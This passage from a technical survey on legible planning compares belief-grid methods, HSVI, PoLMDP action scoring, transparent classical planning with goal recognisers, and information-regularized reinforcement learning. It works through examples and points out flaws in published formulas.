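| 6 | 3,003 | 300,300 | 53,130 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 9,237,800 | 10,015,005 |

The problem of the car at the crossing has 1,705 states. With its two types, a grid of resolution 10 needs 18,755 values, which any computer can handle easily. With ten types, a grid of the same resolution would need more than 157 million.

### Updating only what matters

Grid-RTDP, the other 2024 algorithm, uses the same grid but updates only part of it. It is a variant of real-time dynamic programming, which simulates one run after another from the initial state and belief. At each step, the algorithm updates the value of the current combination of state and belief, takes the action that looks best, and moves to one of the possible outcomes. It never updates combinations that no promising action leads to. The initial values are heuristic estimates, which should be optimistic because a good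 action that looks bad at the start might never be tried.

This helps most when a legible agent would encounter few of the possibilities. An agent that signals clearly for A from the start will rarely face an observer who is nearly sure of B, so the algorithm rarely needs the grid points for that belief. Miura and colleagues found that Grid-RTDP's results at any given time were comparable to those of an existing approach without guarantees, a description that fits UCT. If so, someone whose problem has few enough goals for a grid can have the guarantees without losing much speed.

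*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) instead of using a grid. HSVI stores an upper and a lower bound for each combination of state and belief that it visits. It takes the action with the best upper bound, moves to the outcome that contributes most to the uncertainty, and updates both bounds on the way back. When the bounds for the initial state are close enough, the user knows how good the policy is. The value can jump between neighbouring beliefs, so each pair of bounds applies to only one belief, whereas in a POMDP it would also constrain the values of nearby beliefs.

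HSVI is therefore sensitive to the initial bounds. If the worst penalty per step is 1.41 and γ is 0.99, the simplest lower bound comes from assuming that penalty at every step forever, which totals −141. But if a known policy reaches the goal in 12 steps, the total belief penalty can't be worse than about −16. In the paper's tests, which ended when the gap fell below 0.001 or after an hour, bounds based on a known policy mostly gave better results, especially for legibility and explicability. The search converged much faster for predictability, probably in part because that maze had fewer open spaces and so fewer routes.

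All these methods still have to track the observer's beliefs, which becomes the largest part of the computation when there are many goals. PoLMDP avoids this tracking by giving each state and action a fixed legibility score, so ordinary value iteration works again.

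## Scoring each action for legibility without tracking belief

*Guess what I'm doing*, by Faria, Melo and Paiva, introduces the policy legible MDP (PoLMDP). It scores each action in a given state by how strongly the action suggests the true goal, and the agent maximizes the total score.

*Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) gives the example of a maze with two goals, A and B. One of the shortest routes to B passes through A, so someone watching the agent set off might well expect it to stop there. An ordinary MDP solver may return this route, since no other is shorter. PoLMDP selects an equally short route that leads away from A from the start.

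### Three steps

The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a reward function for each possible goal and solve the MDP for each, which gives the Q-values Q(s, a, g).
2. Score every action in every state for the true goal g\*, using the formula below.
3. Solve one more MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, but with the score as the reward.

score(s, a) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g\*)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a, g))

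The sum is over all goals g. In the three-road example, turning left has a Q-value of −5 for A and −7 for B. With β = 1, turning left scores exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−7)), or 0.88, for an agent heading to A. The middle road scores 0.5 and the right road 0.12.

Step 1 takes no more work than it does with belief tracking, because a Boltzmann observer model uses the same Q-values. Step 3 takes less work because it needs only one value per state and no belief grid. The resulting policy is stationary, so a robot can look up each action in a table. In Faria's maze tests, PoLMDP always found a solution within two hours, while the L-MDP solver often ran out of time.

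### Normalizing over goals instead of actions

The three scores above equal the beliefs of a Bayesian observer who starts undecided, but only because the example is symmetrical. Faria derives the score from Bayes' rule with equal priors and treats the formula as the probability of a state and action given the goal. The probabilities of an agent's possible actions in one state should add up to 1, but the scores of the three roads for goal A add up to 1.5, while each road's scores add up to 1 over the goals.

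This matters when one goal is closer than the other. Suppose that an agent near A has two possible actions, and that β = 1:

| | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | Score for A | Probability if bound for A | Probability if bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | −2 | −8 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second action | −4 | −10 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both actions score almost 1 for A. But an agent bound for B is exactly as likely to take each action as an agent bound for A, so a Bayesian observer learns nothing about the agent's goal from seeing either one.

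To see where the high score comes from, let Z(s, g) be the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′, g)) over all actions a′. The Boltzmann probability π(a | s, g) is exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) divided by Z(s, g), so the score can also be written as

score(s, a) = Z(s, g\*) × π(a | s, g\*) / Σ Z(s, g) × π(a | s, g)

This is Bayes' rule with Z(s, g) in place of the prior. Z is large when the agent can easily reach g from s, so the score equals the belief of an observer who favours nearby goals before seeing the action. This hidden prior makes A about 400 times as probable as B in the table, and it changes whenever the agent moves.

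With two goals, the hidden prior doesn't affect which action scores highest in a given state, because it multiplies the odds for every action by the same amount, but with three goals it can. Suppose a courier bound for A can take one of two streets. By the first, reaching A or C costs 5 and reaching B costs 8. By the second, reaching A or B costs 5 and reaching C costs 7. The first street scores 0.49 and the second 0.47, so the first looks slightly more legible. But if the observer has ruled out B and is undecided between A and C, taking the first street lowers the belief in A to 0.36, while taking the second raises it to 0.81.

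### Position as a substitute for memory

A prior that favours nearby goals is reasonable for an observer who comes across the agent halfway through its task, but less suitable for one who saw where it started. Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor ten steps long, and an agent bound for B starts two steps from A. It can step left or right, at a cost of 1 per step. With β = 1, its first step towards B scores only 0.02 because A is still much closer, although an observer who started undecided would now give B a probability of 0.88. The second step scores 0.12, when that probability is already 0.98. The agent may therefore take a costly shortcut to get away from A when the observer is already almost sure that it isn't going there.

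Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for robot arms avoids this problem by comparing the cost of reaching each goal from the current position with the cost from the starting point. PoLMDP can do the same if the builder subtracts each goal's value at the starting state from that goal's Q-values before calculating the score. The two steps in the corridor then score 0.88 and 0.98, which match the Bayesian beliefs exactly, and the policy is still stationary for a given starting state.

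The corrected score works so well here because the agent's position contains most of the relevant history. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels, and the belief depends only on where the agent started and where it is now.

This no longer holds when outcomes are random. In the blocks world, a failed attempt to put R on A changes the observer's belief but leaves the blocks where they were. PoLMDP then gives each action the same score as before, with or without the correction, so its stationary policy makes the same choice again even if the observer no longer needs the signal. PoLMDP can plan for random outcomes, but it can't take account of what the observer learned from a failed action.

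Faria justifies leaving out the history because each choice in an MDP depends only on the current state. That is true of the agent's choices, but the observer's belief about the agent's goal also depends on earlier choices. Tosses of a biased coin are independent too, yet someone who doesn't know the bias learns more from ten heads in a row than from one.

### The relation to L-MDP

Faria presents PoLMDP as a variant of L-MDP that uses a different distance and calculates the belief in advance. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Here it always equals 1 minus the true goal's score. For example, if the true goal has a score of 0.88, it is 0.12 below certainty and the other goals together are 0.12 above zero, so the distance is half of 0.24, or 0.12.

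The choice of distance matters little. Total variation and the Euclidean distance that Miura and Zilberstein used lead to the same policies when there are two goals. With more goals, they differ only because the Euclidean distance also depends on how the observer divides the remaining belief among the other goals.

Three changes turn L-MDP into PoLMDP: replacing the observer's belief before each action with the hidden prior, measuring the distance by total variation, and adding 1 to the reward. Replacing the belief removes the dependence on history. Adding 1 can change the best policy completely, even though it is a constant.

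### When a positive score rewards delay

PoLMDP's score, unlike L-MDP's reward, is always positive, so it encourages delay if the agent stops scoring at its goal.

Suppose that each unit of cost on the three roads takes one step and that the score stays the same along each road. A fourth road is as clear as the left one but twice as long. Without discounting, the totals for an agent bound for A are:

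| Road | Steps to A | Score per step | Total score | Total of score − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0.88 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Right | 7 | 0.12 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Long left | 10 | 0.88 | 8.8 | −1.2 |

The agent prefers the long road to the short one, although both are equally clear. Discounting doesn't fix this. With γ = 0.9, driving straight down the left road earns a total of 3.6, while driving back and forth on it forever would earn 8.8 if every move scored 0.88.

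The incentive is different if the agent can stay at its goal, A, and keep scoring. An agent bound for a rival goal, B, can always travel via A, so from any starting point, reaching B costs at most as much as going to A and then to B. The gap between the cost of reaching B and the cost of reaching A is therefore never larger than it is at A, and the same is true for every other rival goal. No other place can score higher than A, so the agent has a reason to go there. But places beyond A, on the side away from B, may score just as high, because the gap can be just as large there.

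PoLMDP's definition has no final state, so the programmer must decide how an episode ends. Faria's discussion of its limitations covers the memory needed for a full model of the environment, but not delay. In Faria's simulations of two agents collecting food, both the legible and the ordinary teams completed 743 of 750 scenarios within the limit of 200 steps, and Faria traced the other seven to a software error. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) allowed up to 600 steps for a similar task and 800 for a pursuit task. A step limit cuts off an agent that loiters, but it gives the agent no reason to hurry unless the planner takes the limit into account.

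A builder who wants the task to end at the goal can subtract 1 from every score. The reward is then the negative total variation distance, and the short left road becomes the best choice, as the last column of the table shows. As with a task cost, the penalty for every extra step is guaranteed to prevent endless loitering only if γ is 1. Repeating a signal doesn't reduce this penalty, because the score for an action in a given state is fixed. PoLMDP is safer in this respect than belief tracking, where an agent can keep reducing its later penalties by repeating a signal.

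Miura and Zilberstein's 2020 paper describes another way to make the end of the task affect the score. The agent can end the task with a special "declare" action, which is available only at its true goal. An agent with a different goal could not declare there, so the observer becomes certain of the goal. The penalty falls to zero only when the agent finishes.

The small task cost that *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* adds to its legibility penalty wouldn't stop an agent from delaying under PoLMDP's original score. With a cost of 0.01 per step, an agent on the left road still gains 0.87 for every step it delays. The cost has to be at least 1 per step to guarantee that no step yields a net gain.

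### How much the agent may lose

The definition of PoLMDP doesn't guarantee that the actions it generates are optimal for the task, although Faria describes them as a subset of the optimal actions. That description is true in the maze with two equally short routes. On the three roads, however, the left turn has the highest score even though it isn't optimal, and it would still score 0.88 if the left and right roads were each 100 units longer.

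Subtracting 1 helps here too. The longer left road would then have a total penalty of about 12.5 and the middle road 2, so an agent that doesn't discount would take the middle road. To control this directly, the builder can use the per-step limit δ that Miura and Zilberstein proposed for L-MDP. With δ = 0, the agent uses legibility only to choose among optimal actions, as Faria describes.

A limit on the total loss is also practical, because the linear program for a constrained MDP here needs variables only for the physical states, so it is about as small as the one for an ordinary MDP.

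### What β controls

Faria describes β as controlling how closely the score follows the optimal expected reward for the task. A higher β makes the score more sensitive to differences between the goals, but it does not make the agent more efficient. If β is 0, every action scores 1/N, where N is the number of goals, so the agent has no preference. If β is very large, an action scores almost 1 when its Q-value is higher for the true goal than for any other, and almost 0 when it is higher for a rival. On the three roads, the left turn has the highest score for every β above 0.

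The value of β does affect how far the agent goes to make its goal clearer. With two goals, the score depends on how much higher the action's Q-value is for the true goal:

| β | Score if 2 units higher | Score if 6 units higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.998 | Almost 1 |

With β = 0.25, an agent gains 0.20 per step by widening the difference from two units to six, which may justify a long detour, but it gains almost nothing from the same change with β = 3.

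The right β also depends on how the builder sets the task rewards. In Faria's food-collecting experiments, the agents received 1 for picking up the right item and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. An item that takes k more steps to reach therefore has a value of 0.9^k, so all Q-values are between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and two goals, no score can be below 0.27 or above 0.73.

These discounted rewards also lower the scores of early signals. Suppose an action leaves the agent 10 steps closer to the true goal than to the other goal. If the goals are 20 and 30 steps away, the Q-values are 0.12 and 0.04, and with β = 1 the action scores 0.52. If they are 1 and 11 steps away, it scores 0.64. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, both scores would be above 0.999. Discounted goal rewards therefore require a much larger β, especially if the agent should make its goal clear from far away.

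### Choosing between PoLMDP and belief tracking

PoLMDP is the better choice when there are too many goals or states to track beliefs, or when the robot must act from a simple table. It also suits observers who see the agent only briefly, such as people passing a delivery robot, because they have little history to remember. When actions have mostly predictable outcomes, the agent's current position reveals much of its history, and the correction for the starting state is worth adding.

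Belief tracking is worth the extra computation if the agent should stop signalling once the observer has understood, or if failed attempts and messages give the observer information that isn't in the physical state. With two or three goals and a few thousand states, a belief grid is small enough for an ordinary computer. Faria compared PoLMDP only with an L-MDP solver that used UCT. Miura and colleagues' grid methods came later, so the difference in speed may now be smaller for problems of this size.

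Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PoLMDP is simple to compute, but object that it needs optimal Q-values before it can score an action, and these keep changing while other agents are still learning. Their own method adds a term for the observer's belief to the task reward. Faria and colleagues nevertheless kept PoLMDP for their work on teams, partly because Liu and colleagues' method assumes that every agent acts legibly.

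A builder who is unsure whether to track belief can start with PoLMDP and run its policy in simulation with a Bayesian observer. This takes little compute because following one fixed policy doesn't require a search through all possible beliefs. If the simulated belief in the true goal rises early and stays high, belief tracking can add little. If not, the PoLMDP policy can still provide the first estimates for UCT.

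## Revealing the goal early in deterministic planning tasks

Every method so far starts by solving an MDP for each goal, which usually means storing a value for every state. Ten lettered blocks can be stacked in about 59 million ways, so this is often impractical even in deterministic tasks. For these tasks, classical planners instead describe a state by a list of facts, such as "A is on S", and an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. They then search for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal, examining only the states the search reaches.

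MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, adapted this kind of search to make an agent's goal obvious. In their example, two people meet in a corridor, and one who has decided to pass on the right steps to that side early so that the other can see it in time. Their planner contains a goal recogniser, a program that infers goals from actions, and searches for actions that will make the recogniser favour the true goal.

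### When the goal is clear enough

A transparent planning task consists of the facts and actions, the initial state, the possible goals, the agent's true goal, a sensor model for agents that cannot see everything, the observer's prior, and the recogniser the observer is assumed to use. MacNally and colleagues call the prior and the recogniser together an observer stereotype. They state the problem as a POMDP, but in all their experiments the agent sees everything and its actions are deterministic. Each action then leads to one physical state and one belief, so an ordinary search is enough to solve the problem.

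The agent succeeds when the true goal is ahead of every rival by at least 1/n, where n is the number of goals:

b(g\*) ≥ 1/n + the highest b(g) among the other goals

With two goals, this means a belief of at least 0.75 in the true goal and at most 0.25 in the other. With equal priors, the simpler condition that no rival be more probable than the true goal is already met before the agent acts.

The condition becomes weak when there are many goals. If the other n − 1 goals are equally likely, the true goal needs a probability of (2n − 1)/n², which is 0.56 for three goals but less than 0.10 for twenty. With twenty goals, an observer at this threshold would consider the true goal the most likely one, but would still assign a probability of more than 0.90 to the others combined. A fixed threshold is better when the observer needs to be confident.

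To compare plans, MacNally and colleagues use the negative Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and certainty, a measure that Miura and Zilberstein later used as well. A plan's utility is the average of this value over its steps, so adding a step that leaves the observer's belief unchanged can raise the utility. For example, if a plan scores −0.71 at its first step and −0.17 at its second, its average is −0.44. A third step that leaves the belief unchanged also scores −0.17 and raises the average to −0.35, whereas it would lower a total. The planner avoids adding such steps only because its search stops as soon as it finds a state that meets the success condition.

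The task does not require the agent to reach its goal, so the agent may move away from the goal if that makes it clearer to the observer. MacNally and colleagues suggest switching to an ordinary planner once the observer understands what the goal is.

### Three goal recognisers

The experiments use three recognisers, each named after its inventors' initials and the year. Each computes a likelihood for every goal from the observed actions O, and Bayes' rule then gives the belief.

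*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced RG09, which accepts a goal only if some optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. In one example, an agent may be spelling YEAR, YEAST or TRAY, and the optimal plans for each word have a cost of 14. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Only TRAY has a plan with a cost of 14 that includes these actions in this order, so RG09 rules out the other two words.

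This rules out mistakes and suboptimal actions taken to signal a goal. In the three-road example, the middle road is the only optimal choice for either goal, so a left turn has zero likelihood under both A and B, and RG09 cannot explain it.

RG10, from Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, is more tolerant. For each goal, it compares the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions with the cost of the best plan that does not:

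Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

The likelihood falls as the cost of fitting the observed actions into a plan for the goal rises. For a left turn, Δ is 5 − 4 = 1 for A and 7 − 4 = 3 for B. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.27 and 0.05, and the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.85. This is close to the 0.88 from the Bayesian update used in earlier sections and is high enough to meet the success condition.

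In the 2018 paper, MacNally and colleagues print the RG10 formula with exp(−β × Δ) in the denominator, which an implementation needs to change to exp(β × Δ). Ramírez and Geffner originally define the ratio P(O | G) / P(not O | G) as exp(−β × Δ), which gives the formula above. With the printed sign, wasteful behaviour would count in a goal's favour, and a left turn would lower the belief in A to 0.43. The printed formula also contradicts the paper's description of RG10 as preferring goals with a small Δ.

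RG10 compares the observed actions with the best plan that avoids them, rather than with the best plan overall. Ramírez and Geffner justify this with an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. One goal is straight above it, and the other two are above and to the left and right. The agent's first move is up, which is optimal for all three goals, so RG09 cannot separate them. But an agent bound for either side goal could just as well have started with a sideways move, which would have added two steps to the path to the middle goal. With β = 1, RG10 gives the middle goal a probability of 0.47 and each of the others 0.27.

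RG10 approximates the likelihood using only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, RG10 gives those actions a likelihood of 0.5, although they should appear in only a quarter of cases. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the two best plans differ in cost.

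The third recogniser, POM17, ignores cost. It relies on landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition*, proposed two ways of using them. One estimates how much of each goal the agent has completed. If an agent takes E off A and puts it on D, for example, this estimate is 0.66 for RED, 0.58 for SAD and 0.54 for BED. The other gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. MacNally and colleagues use a simplified version, in which the likelihood is proportional to

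(landmark actions for G observed so far) / (number of goals whose landmarks overlap with those of G)

All three roads lead to both goals, so no road is a landmark for either. An observer of this kind therefore learns nothing about the goal when the agent turns onto one of them.

### Searching for the next action

The transparent planner chooses one action at a time. Before each action, it searches through possible continuations and calculates what the recogniser would believe after each. If it finds a state that meets the success condition, it takes the first action on the way there. Otherwise it takes the first action towards the state with the highest utility.

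To keep the search small, the planner keeps a state only if at least one fact is true in it that was not true in any state generated earlier. MacNally and colleagues also count the observer's belief in each goal, rounded to two decimals, as a fact. The planner therefore keeps a familiar arrangement of blocks if the observer's belief in one of the goals has a new value, such as 0.62. Among the states it keeps, the planner explores those with the highest utility first.

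Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations, but with this pruning, a search with these facts and two goals generates at most about 12,000 states, by the paper's bound. However, the planner may miss the best plan. If it has already seen A on S in one state and H on the table in another, it will discard a state that merely combines the two, even if the combination would have been the clearest signal.

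### Estimating the cost of plans cheaply

Most of the computation goes into calculating the beliefs. RG10 needs two plan costs for every goal, and these change whenever the observer sees another action. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) puts the total at 2 × goals × observations, or 400 planning problems for 20 goals and 10 observed actions. Its algorithm avoids the "not O" plans and needs to solve at most 220 planning problems in this case, and as few as 20 if the initial plans remain usable.

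A recogniser only has to do this for what the agent did, whereas a transparent planner has to do it for everything the agent might do. In the blocks problems of Ramírez and Geffner, with 20 possible words, an optimal planner took about 2,100 seconds to analyse one complete sequence of actions, and a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds took 53 seconds. Even at the faster speed, examining 1,000 states would take almost 15 hours for each action.

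MacNally and colleagues therefore estimate the costs without solving the planning problems. Their estimate, hFF, is the length of an easily found plan for a simplified problem in which facts stay true once they become true. In the blocks world, for instance, the hand still counts as empty after it picks up a block.

The estimate works less well for plans that must avoid the observed sequence, because the requirement has no effect at the start, when no plan has followed that sequence yet. The planner therefore considers each point where a plan could leave the sequence. For each one, it adds the cost of the actions up to that point to the hFF estimate for the rest, requiring the next action to differ from the observed one, and it uses the lowest total. It can reuse the lowest total from the previous state, so each new action requires only one new estimate per goal. With these shortcuts, the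 planner chose an action in 0.2 to 0.7 seconds on average.

However, rough cost estimates can lead to wrong beliefs about the goal. In the same blocks problems, the true word was always among the most probable when Ramírez and Geffner used the optimal planner, but only 73% of the time when they used the fast one. In their other domains, the fast planner did nearly as well as the optimal one when given the full sequence of actions.

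### Spelling BASH

MacNally and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with a robot that has to spell BASH with four blocks, while the observer thinks the word may also be HABS. The most efficient way to start either word is to pick up H and put it on the table, but this would not help the observer tell which word the robot is spelling. The robot picks up S instead, which is an efficient first action only for BASH. It then builds ASH on top of B.

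This makes the word obvious, but B is now at the bottom of the tower and belongs at the top, so the robot can't finish the word there. All four blocks are in one tower, so the robot's only possible action is to take A off again. If the observer is convinced by then, the robot can take the tower apart and spell BASH. If not, it may put A back on S to repeat the signal. The pruning rule does not prevent such a loop, because the same arrangement counts as new if the belief has changed by a hundredth.

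MacNally and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which an adult kept bumping into a closed cupboard until a toddler understood that the adult wanted to put something inside. Repetition made sense there because the adult needed help, but it is less useful to a robot that could have just spelled the word.

### Comparison with an ordinary planner

The experiments compared the transparent planner with LAMA, a widely used classical planner that heads for its goal and ignores the observer. There were 184 problems in nine domains, including blocks, parcel deliveries, a planetary rover and a simplified version of the board game Ticket to Ride. The simulated observer used each recogniser in turn, with equal priors. MacNally and colleagues counted the actions until the belief met the success condition, and divided the transparent planner's count by LAMA's. A ratio below 1 means that the transparent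 planner revealed its goal sooner:

| Domain | RG09 | RG10 | POM17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Grid | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Grid with obstacles | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ticket to Ride | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Campus | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Logistics | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Kitchen | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Rover | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.78 |

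With an RG10 observer, the transparent planner revealed its goal sooner in 141 problems and later in only one. In the problems where it was sooner, it saved between one and five actions on average, depending on the domain. These gains are useful if the observer has to react quickly. However, the count stops when the observer has understood the goal, so it doesn't include setbacks to the task, such as the robot burying B under three other blocks.

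Some of the gains probably require no extra actions. If an RG09 observer knows the exact costs, a single wasted action reduces the probability of the true goal to zero, so the agent can signal its goal only by choosing among equally short plans. The ratios for RG09 and RG10 are the same on the grids and in intrusion detection, which suggests that the planner mostly signaled this way in those domains. On an open grid, for example, it can choose whether to go up or sideways first.

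### Why the wrong recogniser reverses the gain

With a POM17 observer, the transparent planner was faster in 30 problems and slower in 56. In intrusion detection, it needed almost twice as many actions as LAMA. This was because it always planned for an observer who used RG10, even when the simulated observer used a different recogniser.

Suppose that two goals require the same two landmark actions first, and then each requires its own series of landmark actions. An agent that heads straight for its goal has completed two landmarks for each goal after two steps, so the belief in its true goal is 0.5. Every further step adds a landmark for the true goal only. At the sixth step the count is six to two, the belief is 0.75, and the agent has succeeded. Another agent first makes a three-action detour to signal its goal to an observer who reasons about costs. None of the three actions is a landmark,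 so a POM17 observer learns nothing from them, and the agent succeeds only at the ninth step, which gives a ratio of 9/6 = 1.5.

The effect was strongest where landmarks make up most of a sensible plan. In the campus, kitchen and intrusion problems, there are few ways to reach each goal, so almost every useful action is a landmark and every loop delays the next landmark. In the rover problems, the transparent planner also put off actions shared by several goals because they looked uninformative, although it needed them for its own goal. LAMA had an advantage here because it uses landmarks to guide its search, so it tends to reach them early.

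Collecting landmarks isn't a safe general strategy either, because LAMA was slower in most domains when the observer reasoned about costs. MacNally and colleagues suggest that a transparent planner with a built-in landmark recogniser might do well with landmark observers, but they did not build one. They also left tests with people to future work, so the results do not show which of the three recognisers is closest to a human observer. A builder who doesn't know which one to use can at least test a finished plan on all three, and distrust any signal that works for only one.

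### Legible plans from an off-the-shelf planner

A builder may prefer not to write a special planner. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a method that needs only existing software. According to Persiani's 2022 thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, a workshop had accepted the work in 2021. The method has three steps:

1. Ask a diverse planner for up to 200 different plans for the true goal. Such a planner finds one plan, forbids it, finds another, and so on.
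2. Calculate what the observer would believe after each step of each plan, score each belief by how close it is to certainty about the true goal, and average the scores over the plan.
3. Subtract a penalty for every action and choose the plan with the highest result.

Every candidate plan reaches the goal, so the robot never has to abandon its task to send a signal, but the method can only choose among the plans the planner produces. Without a length penalty, legibility improved over the optimal plan by an average of 31% with 50 candidates and 54% with 200, but the chosen plans were 1.36 and 2.09 times as long as the optimal ones.

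The recogniser divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. The likelihood is proportional to exp(ratio / τ), where τ = 1/β as before. For a left turn on the three roads, the ratio is 4/5 for A and 4/7 for B. With τ = 1, the belief in A rises to only 0.56, because the ratios cannot differ by more than 1. With τ = 0.1, the belief rises to 0.91.

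Using a ratio also makes the same detour less convincing in a longer task. If every road were 100 units longer, the ratios would be 104/105 and 104/107, and the belief with τ = 0.1 would be 0.55. RG10 would still give 0.85, because it depends on the difference in cost. A builder who uses the ratio therefore has to adjust τ to the length of the task.

Persiani and Hellström calculate clarity with the observer's model of the task and length with the robot's own. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas for survivors. It takes a route over some rough ground to avoid heading towards the wrong rooms. A commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles, and so has no reason to find the route strange.

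They tested the method on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plan with the optimal one when the observer sees everything and the planner supplies 200 candidates. The legibility figures are ratios of average scores, not of probabilities:

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, penalty 0.01 | Length, penalty 0.01 |
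|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Lifts | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the blocks and logistics domains, the long plans contain loops of actions that keep raising the score, much like the robot that keeps replacing A. A penalty of 0.01 per action removes most of the extra length in logistics and keeps a good part of the gain in legibility. But plans in the blocks domain are still two and a half times as long as necessary, and on the grid the robot walks 22% further for no measurable benefit. A penalty of 0.1 removes nearly all the extra length, but also nearly all the gain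 in legibility. The penalty therefore has to be set separately for each domain, and in some domains the optimal plan is already about as legible as any alternative.

### Guaranteeing a short list of goals

Another approach requires a minimum of clarity instead of maximizing it. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) define a j-legible plan as one that reaches the true goal and leaves the observer with at most j possible goals. With j = 1, only the true goal remains. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps this definition. The observer tracks the set of states that fit what they have seen, without assigning probabilities, so the builder doesn't need to choose β or τ.

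The definition suits observers with a limited view, since an observer who sees everything will know at the end what the agent has achieved. It also makes planning harder. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

However, a j-legible plan need not reveal the goal early. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a robot that assembles either a chair (a seat, a back and legs) or a table (a surface and legs). They recommend that a robot building the chair start with the seat or the back, because legs could belong to a chair or a table. But their definition depends only on what the observer believes after the last action, so a robot that leaves the seat and back until the end also satisfies it.

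## Training reinforcement learning agents to be easy to infer

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement learning (RL) agent usually doesn't start with a description of what each action does. It acts, receives rewards, and gradually changes its policy to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. The builder can make such an agent legible by adding a term to its rewards, or by training it normally and correcting its choices afterwards. Either way, the agent's behaviour may score well under the builder's formula even though a real observer can infer little from it.

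### Rewarding information about the goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, wanted to train an agent without a model of the observer or any contact with one, since practice with other agents can be dangerous or expensive. Their agent maximizes

expected task reward + w × I(action; goal | state)

The second term is mutual information, which measures how much the agent's action reveals about its goal. One bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely goals. A positive weight w encourages the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative weight encourages it to hide its goal.

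The calculation compares the agent's policy for its current goal, π(a | s, g), with a base policy π₀(a | s), which is the average of its policies over all goals. The information is the average, over goals and states, of the KL divergence between the two:

KL = Σ π(a | s, g) × log₂(π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s))

A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 choosing among the three roads turns left with probability 0.260 if its goal is A and 0.035 if its goal is B. The base policy therefore turns left and right with probability 0.147 each. The middle road adds nothing to the sum because its probability is 0.705 for both goals. If the goal is A, the left road adds 0.21 bits and the right road subtracts 0.07, for a total of 0.14 bits, and the total is the same for B. One choice of road thus gives about a seventh of the information needed to identify the goal.

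The program draws a random goal at the start of each training episode and adds w × KL to the agent's reward at every step. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if high total rewards followed them, so the agent learns to move towards states where it can signal later. The algorithm also adjusts the policy directly, so that the agent's choices in the current state differ more between goals.

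If the observer cannot see the actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, Strouse and colleagues instead use the information about the goal in the agent's states. The bonus is log₂(p(s | g) / p(s)), which is positive in states that the agent visits more often for its current goal than on average. To compute this, the program has to count visits to every state.

Strouse and colleagues tested both versions on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in each of the top corners. Reaching the correct corner earned a reward of 1, and reaching the wrong one earned −1. With w = 0.025, the agent moved sideways towards its goal immediately. With w = −0.025, it went up as far as it could before turning. Both routes are equally short, so the agent earned the same reward either way. They then froze its policy and trained a second agent, which had to reach the same goal but could learn which one it was only by watching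 the first. The second agent took about 30% longer when the first hid its goal than when it shared it. Without an information term, the results were closer to those for sharing, so hiding accounted for most of the difference.

In another game, the agent could open its door with that door's key or walk further for a master key that opened both doors. With w = −0.25, it learned to fetch the master key from about half of its starting positions. With w = 0.25, it took the shortest path, as it did with no information term. The experiments show an agent giving up reward to hide its goal, but not to reveal it.

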